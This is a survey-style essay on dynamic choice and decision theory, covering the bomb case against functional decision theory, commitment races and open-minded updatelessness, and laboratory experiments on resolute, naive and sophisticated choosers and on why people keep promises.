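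The last person in the universe has to take one of two open boxes. The Right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The Left box is free, but it contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in Left because she predicted that this person would take Right. If she had predicted Left, she would have put no bomb in it. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion.

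Functional decision theory recommends taking Left. By the person's prior beliefs, a policy of taking Right costs $100, while a policy of taking Left does no harm unless the predictor errs, which has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of happening. So taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing about $10²⁶. But the person can see the bomb, and MacAskill thinks that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one, and that any plausible theory has to respect this.

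The original story has two loopholes. First, a commenter pointed out that it does not specify what the predictor's model of the person saw. If the model saw an empty Left box, the prediction did not depend on what the person would do on seeing a bomb, so an updateless agent can take Right. Second, the predictor predicted by running a simulation, so people who see the bomb may wonder whether they are the simulation. Someone who would take Left should think this very likely, because the real person would almost never see a bomb. Schmied closes both loopholes with a version in which the predictor foresaw, by unspecified means, what the person would do on seeing the bomb.

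In that version an updateless agent takes Left, and a sophisticated one takes Right. A resolute agent has no plan to keep, as with the transparent boxes. Even if it had made one, McClennen and Gauthier both give reasons to abandon it. McClennen's case for resolve is strongest when keeping the plan is also better from the later standpoint, and burning to death is not better from that standpoint. The commitment also fails Gauthier's test, as the farmer's threat to abandon the lane did, because someone without it would have lost only $100.

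| What the agent faces | Chance to commit before the prediction | Sophisticated | Resolute, if only actual plans count | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver asks for $1,000 in the city | Yes, in the desert | Keeps the money | Pays | Pays |
| The million is visible in the first box | No | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes | Takes only the first |
| The bomb is visible in Left | No | Takes Right | Takes Right | Takes Left |

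A hypothetical version of Gauthier's test would be a middle position. Its followers would pay the driver, leave the $1,000 in the second box and avoid the bomb. Avoiding the bomb would lose them $100 almost every time they faced the dead predictor, but that seems a fair price for never being burned.

### Judging acts and judging agents

Demski does not think it bizarre to take Left. In the comments on MacAskill's essay, he argues that nobody should pose a decision problem without "a well-specified way to predictably put agents into that scenario". If a trillion trillion people who would take Left faced MacAskill's problem, about one would burn and each of the others would save $100. Judging the policy by the one who burns ignores the probabilities given in the problem.

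Demski has since put the point more formally, and would define a decision problem as something that takes a whole decision procedure, puts it through a situation and returns a result. Many philosophers instead treat it as a state of belief and a list of available acts, and ask which act to recommend. Demski's definition rules out some complaints. Suppose a perfect predictor leaves the first transparent box empty only if she foresees that the agent would take the $1,000 on seeing it empty. An agent that would leave the $1,000 in that case can never see an empty box, so nobody can fault it for seeing one and leaving with nothing. The complaint can still arise in the bomb case, because the predictor can err and a person who would take Left might see the bomb.

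MacAskill suspects that the two sides are evaluating different things. Causal decision theory is a standard for acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be asking which decision procedure is best to have. MacAskill proposes judging acts, decision procedures, characters and rules all by their expected effects. On this view, keeping the money once in the city is the right act, but a person who would pay is the right sort of person to be. Demski rejects this compromise because he sees an agent as a collection of decisions that serve a common purpose, and he thinks good advice should not set one decision against another.

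The compromise would not remove the disagreement about the bomb anyway. The predictor is dead and the person will never meet another, so from now on a disposition to take Left can only do harm. Judged by its future effects, the disposition is as bad as the act of taking Left. Supporters of updateless decision theory judge the disposition by its value before the prediction, and the person still has to take one of the boxes.

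Schmied tries to avoid the dispute by making the hypothetical commitment actual. Everyone agrees that people should bind themselves in advance when it would help, for example against a blackmailer who threatens only people he expects to pay. Schmied therefore invites readers to make one "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier, even in situations they have never imagined. People who made it would act as functional decision theory recommends, without having to claim that such acts are rational. Decision theory would still determine which choices are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" would cover "how, precisely, we should force our future selves to be irrational".

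A commitment made today cannot affect a prediction made yesterday, so someone who considers only the commitment's effects has no reason to extend it to earlier predictions. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for human beings, since nobody has yet predicted them accurately enough.

It is also unclear what stops the person at the bomb from changing their mind. Schmied imagines someone who reaches for Right but cannot take it, because they would hate themselves for betraying their past self. If they would rather die than feel that way, they now prefer Left, and a defender of time-slice rationality can agree that they should take it. If not, we are back to the question of why a past commitment should count at all.

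Dai objected that Schmied's proposal gives up the word "rational" too early. Dai considers rationality part of what people ought to do, and thinks there may still be an elegant account on which they should simply always be rational. Schmied answered that the proposal was meant to ease conversation, and that one could equally treat decision theory and commitment theory as two aspects of rationality. Dai worried that persuading people this way would leave the concept more confused in the long run.

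Both would have people keep the great commitment, so their disagreement is about what to evaluate and what to call it. Schmied doesn't accept the milder description as the final truth. When a reader suggested that the best procedure to have doesn't have to produce rational acts, Schmied replied that supporters of updateless theories think the acts themselves are correct, and that these supporters are right. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which introduces Schmied's series of posts, adds that the full view depends on metaphysical claims, such as claims about which possible worlds are real.

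MacAskill disagrees with Schmied and Demski about what to do in the bomb case. The disagreement over the traveller who wakes up in the city is also about what to do. Parfit might call paying "rationally irrational", but that would not settle whether the traveller should pay.

### Committing too early

One of Schmied's readers asked whether the great commitment meant always demanding $9 when splitting $10 with someone who can only accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. Such a commitment would be worth having against people who give in, but if everyone makes it, nobody gets anything.

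Soto sees a general problem here and illustrates it with the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. Suppose daring against someone who swerves is worth 3, swerving against someone who dares is worth 1, and a crash is worth −7 to each driver. A driver who waits to see what the other will do can avoid a crash, but an opponent who knows this will dare, leaving the driver who waits with 1. A driver who commits to daring, and thinks the other is 90% likely to swerve, expects 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 7 = 2. If both reason like this before learning anything about each other, both commit and they crash.

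An agent that commits sooner can gain a bigger advantage, but it must rely on less informed beliefs. Soto describes a trade-off between learning, which helps an agent respond well to its situation, and refusing to let what it learns affect its choices, which makes it harder to manipulate. Even thinking can give an agent information it would have done better not to act on, such as that its opponent is bound to dare.

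Yudkowsky objected in the comments on Soto's post that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it responds to each discovery as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but asked which discoveries the past self should allow to change the agent's later actions. The answer depends on the past self's beliefs, and agents that start with different beliefs may choose policies that clash. Soto was arguing against the idea that superintelligent AI systems will avoid conflict just because they are updateless. Yudkowsky expects such systems to find ways to coordinate. Soto thinks coordination isn't guaranteed, because greater intelligence also makes them better at seeking an advantage over each other.

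An agent might reduce the danger by revising its commitments when it thinks of something new. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) works through a game in which Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first. She has committed to daring whatever happens, because a predictor who foresees this will swerve. Then she sees the predictor dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors are crazy and dare whatever they predict.

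With the same payoffs, suppose p is the probability she thinks she should have given at the outset to the predictor being crazy. A policy of always daring would have been worth 3(1 − p) − 7p, and a policy of swerving when the predictor dares would have been worth 1. The second policy is better if p is more than 20%. If she settles on 50%, her commitment to always dare was worth −2, and she should have committed to the second policy, which was worth 1.

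A closed-minded agent keeps the commitment it made, while an open-minded one follows the commitment it should have made at the start, given everything it can now conceive of. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves. But a sane predictor who knows she is open-minded can dare just to make her think of crazy predictors, and she then gets 1 instead of 3. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best on its wider view. They still prefer the open-minded agent. They think Alice should follow the commitment she should have made, even when it conflicts with the one she actually made.

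## Experiments on planning and promise-keeping

Arguments for resolute choice assume that people can follow a plan even when they would now choose differently without it. Economists have tested this by paying people to make decisions in stages, usually with lotteries much like the two-stage lottery. They have also studied promises between strangers to find out why people keep promises when they would earn more by breaking them.

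### Choosing before and after the draw

In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) gave different groups different versions of one risky choice, with real money at stake. In a problem of this kind, a person has a 25% chance of reaching a choice between £30 for sure and an 80% chance of £50. Some people choose before the first draw and cannot change their minds. Others choose after the draw, if they reach the choice. A third group makes a single choice between a 25% chance of £30 and a 20% chance of £50.

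Cubitt and colleagues found violations of timing independence, the principle that people choose the same way before a chance draw as after it. Expected utility maximisers satisfy this principle, and so do resolute choosers, who choose after the draw what they would have chosen before it. Naive and sophisticated choosers with Allais preferences can violate it, so some of the subjects were probably not resolute.

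Each participant faced only one version, so the experiment cannot show who would have changed their mind. Those who chose after the draw may also never have made a plan, so if resolve requires an actual commitment, they may have had no opportunity to show it.

### Why one choice fits several types

Four hypothetical people face the two-stage lottery. Three follow the made-up rule that deducts $30 for any chance of ending up with nothing, and the fourth maximises expected money.

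| Chooser | Value of the lottery at the start | Choice at the node |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | $795 | Takes the $2,400 |
| Sophisticated | $786 | Takes the $2,400 |
| Resolute | $795 | Gambles |
| Maximises expected money | $825 | Gambles |

An experimenter who sees someone gamble at a decision node cannot tell whether that person is resolute or simply prefers the gamble. Someone who takes the money instead may be naive, sophisticated or an expected utility maximiser who dislikes risk. The experimenter also needs to know what the person would choose if the problem began at that node, and which plan they would pick if they made all their choices at once. Resoluteness can only affect the choices of people whose answers to those two questions conflict.

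To tell naive choosers from sophisticated ones, experimenters need evidence of what people expected to do. Le Yaouanq (2015), in *Anticipating preference reversals*, compares people's demand for commitment with their later behaviour, since a naive person overlooks some commitments that would have helped. Asking people about their plans is less useful. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, point out that people have no incentive to answer honestly, and that the question may prompt them to plan when they otherwise wouldn't. If the experimenter enforces the stated plan, the subject no longer has a later choice.

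Hey and Lotito report that people also give different answers about 25–35% of the time when asked the same question twice. If the figure is 30% and every answer has the same independent chance of being a slip, that chance is about 18%, and only about 54% of people will give three answers without a slip. A researcher who sorted people by three answers would therefore have at least one wrong answer from nearly half of them.

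People may also drop a plan because they don't update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, even if they don't have Allais preferences. Georgalos (2016) had people make investment decisions before and after part of the uncertainty was resolved, and rejected the hypothesis of Bayesian updating for more than half of them. Most studies of discounting have a related problem because they ask about several delays on a single day. Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024), in *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark*, argue that a test of dynamic inconsistency has to return to the same people later.

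To test separability, researchers need to give people the same choice after different histories. In *Are bygones bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005) set out to do this with three treatments. Researchers can seldom make this comparison using evidence from outside the laboratory. For example, contestants on the television show *Deal or No Deal* seem to take different risks depending on their earlier luck, but lucky and unlucky contestants rarely face the same remaining options.

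### Sorting people into types

Hey and Lotito gave 50 students at the University of York 12 decision trees, with prizes of up to £150. One tree closely resembles McClennen's example with the extra ticket. A student can take a ticket that has a 25% chance of paying £31 and otherwise pays £1, or enter a lottery with a 25% chance of reaching the choice between £30 and the gamble on £50. As in that example, each of the three types chooses differently.

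The students also bid for the right to play each tree. The bids help identify naive choosers, who bid as though they will gamble and then take the sure money. Students worked in groups of five, and each received £20 for taking part. After the students had made all their choices, one of the 12 trees was picked at random for each group. The highest bidder for that tree paid the second-highest bid and collected what they had won in it.

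Hey and Lotito used all 24 bids and choices from each student to estimate which type fitted that student best. They classified 25 students as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated. Of the 28 who clearly departed from expected utility theory, they classified 15 as naive, 12 as resolute and 1 as sophisticated.

Some of these classifications are uncertain. One student classified as naive had estimated probabilities of 63% naive, 31% sophisticated and 6% resolute. The incentives were also weak, since a student's choice in a given tree had only about a 1-in-60 chance of affecting their earnings. Hey and Lotito were surprised to find so many resolute students. They suggest that students had time to work out a strategy and see its advantages because they were given 15 minutes to practise and bid on each set of four trees. People who make decisions without such practice may be less resolute.

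Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a simpler task with 71 subjects in Rome. In each of 27 problems, a subject divided €40 between Left and Right. A random draw picked one side, and the subject divided the money on that side between Left and Right again, losing the rest. A second draw then decided which side's money the subject kept. At the end, the experimenters paid each subject for one randomly chosen problem.

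The experimenters added a fourth type, the myopic chooser, who treats the first division as if it settled the final payment. They calculated how each type would divide the money, assuming all four had the same attitude to risk. The table gives the amount placed on Left at first, and then the amount placed on Left again if Left wins.

| Type | Left always has a 60% chance | Left has a 70% chance, then 80% if it wins |
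|---|---|---|
| Myopic | €20.00, then €10.00 | €22.09, then €15.24 |
| Naive | €25.55, then €12.78 | €30.95, then €21.36 |
| Resolute | €25.55, then €18.33 | €30.95, then €26.43 |
| Sophisticated | €20.00, then €10.00 | €24.69, then €17.04 |

In the first problem, myopic and sophisticated choosers make the same choices. Naive and resolute choosers start the same way in both problems and differ only after the draw. The experimenters therefore needed many problems to tell the types apart.

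The resolute type fitted best for 39 of the 71 subjects, the sophisticated type for 16, and the naive or myopic type for the other 16. But for 35 subjects, no type fitted significantly better than all the others. Of the remaining 36, who could be classified with more confidence, 61% were resolute. The published version, *Dynamic decision making. What do people do?* (2011), also reports a resolute majority.

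This is the best evidence here that ordinary people can be resolute, but the task made resoluteness fairly easy. Subjects had to wait 45 seconds before confirming the first division and 15 seconds before confirming the second, so a plan might need to last only about a minute. Their own attitude to risk was the only temptation to abandon it.

Caferra, Hey and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, repeated the task with unknown probabilities, which subjects had to estimate from a box of moving coloured squares. They gave 35 problems to 116 students in Bari. Half received real money for one problem, about €7 on average, and the rest played for hypothetical sums. This time the researchers counted expected utility maximisers separately and had no category for naive planners.

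| Experiment | Naive or myopic | Sophisticated | Resolute | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito | 25 | 5 | 20 | Not separate |
| Hey and Panaccione | 16 | 16 | 39 | Not separate |
| Caferra and colleagues, paid | 3 | 1 | 21 | 33 |
| Caferra and colleagues, unpaid | 5 | 0 | 14 | 39 |

The 21 subjects classified as resolute in the paid group may not be resolute. Before the experiment, Caferra and colleagues simulated each type to check whether their method would identify it correctly. The method misclassified expected utility maximisers as resolute choosers 38% of the time. At that rate, about 22 of 58 expected utility maximisers would be classified as resolute. The real error rate may be lower, because the final analysis penalised the more complicated types, but the result adds little to the case that people are resolute.

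Nebout and Willinger (2014), in *Are Non-Expected Utility individuals really Dynamically Inconsistent?*, first identified the subjects who violated expected utility theory, then checked whether they kept to their plans. Most did, which the researchers describe as a theoretical puzzle. But this result doesn't show that these subjects were resolute, since sophisticated choosers also keep to their plans.

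Other people's choices do depart from their plans. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020), subjects bet on the colour of a draw from an urn with unknown proportions of colours, before and after receiving a signal about the draw. Most subjects who were neutral about unknown chances were dynamically consistent and also satisfied separability. Most of those who disliked unknown chances violated at least one of the two principles, which theory predicts they can't generally satisfy together.

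### Why people keep promises

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006) studied promises in a game between two strangers. The first player can end the game with $5 each or trust the second. If trusted, the second player can keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and give the first a 5/6 chance of $12. Cooperating therefore costs the second player $4.

In an experiment by Charness and Dufwenberg, 20 of 45 second players cooperated when the players could not communicate. When second players could send a message beforehand, which many used to make a promise, 28 of 42 cooperated. Charness and Dufwenberg attributed the increase to guilt about disappointing a partner whose expectations the promise had raised. In support, they found that second players who cooperated tended to think their partners expected it.

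That correlation could also arise because people who mean to cooperate assume that others expect them to. Second players also chose what to do if trusted without knowing whether their partners had trusted them, so the experiment did not test whether they would keep their word after receiving the benefit.

A promise both commits the person who makes it and raises the other person's expectations. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separated these effects by switching partners. Two people exchanged messages before they knew which of them would decide how to divide the money. Some of the deciders then got a new partner, who might have received a promise from someone else. New partners did not know about the switch, so those who had received a promise still expected it to be kept.

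The two explanations make different predictions. If deciders want to avoid guilt about disappointing their partners, it should not matter who made the promise. If they have a fixed dislike of breaking their own word, they should keep their own promise but not a stranger's.

Vanberg found that deciders did not cooperate more when someone else's promise had raised their partner's expectations. He concluded that changes in expectations cannot explain the effect of promises, and that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake.

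One objection is that the decider did not cause the new partner's expectations, and people may feel guilty only about disappointing expectations they created. Vanberg's subjects also talked before they knew who would decide, so they may have been making a mutual agreement. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, only one side made a promise. Breaking an agreement might feel worse, since the other person has given their word too.

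Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer (2017) later varied how much promisees could expect, and found that people were more likely to keep a promise when expectations were higher. This suggests that people can dislike both breaking their word and letting a promisee down. Neither this study nor the earlier one had people make a private resolution, which raises nobody else's expectations.

### From behaviour to rationality

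If the resolute subjects in York and Rome were classified correctly, some people can carry out a plan that they would not choose afresh, which answers the worry that resolute choice is psychologically impossible. It may even be possible in more cases than McClennen needed. According to Lotito, McClennen thought people could plausibly be resolute when both their earlier and later selves would gain by it, but in the tree with the £31 ticket only the earlier self gains.

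The experiments provide less evidence about how people follow through on their plans. A student who gambles as planned may be overriding a preference for the sure money. They may instead prefer to gamble because of the risks they have already borne, as in Machina's model. Or they may dislike abandoning a plan, or not reconsider it. All four explanations lead to the same choice. Researchers could begin to separate them by offering different sums for breaking the plan. Someone with a fixed dislike of breaking it would give in once the sum was large enough. Asking people to think again before they choose would help identify those who follow through only because they do not reconsider.

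The promise experiments have a similar gap, because they may not distinguish people who follow Gauthier's test from people who dislike breaking their word. A person who follows the test keeps a promise that has left them better off, and has no commitment to keep when a stranger made the promise. Someone who dislikes breaking their word could behave in much the same way. Increasing what a person gives up by keeping the promise would help to distinguish the two, since someone with a fixed dislike would eventually break the promise, even where Gauthier's test still favours keeping it.

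Even a perfect account of people's motives would not settle whether resolute choice is rational. Many people have Allais preferences, but defenders of expected utility theory do not take that as evidence that the preferences are rational, and they can treat resolute behaviour the same way. Feasibility matters more, because advising people to be resolute would be pointless if nobody could do it. But feasibility does not show that resolute choice is rational either, since people can do many things that they have no good reason to do.

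Hey and Panaccione recognise this limit when they discuss policy. They suggest that if most people are resolute, governments may have less need to protect them from their later choices, provided that their original preferences are the true ones. They add, "But who knows?" Experimenters can measure what someone prefers before and after the draw, but they need a theory of rational choice to say which preference the person should have followed.
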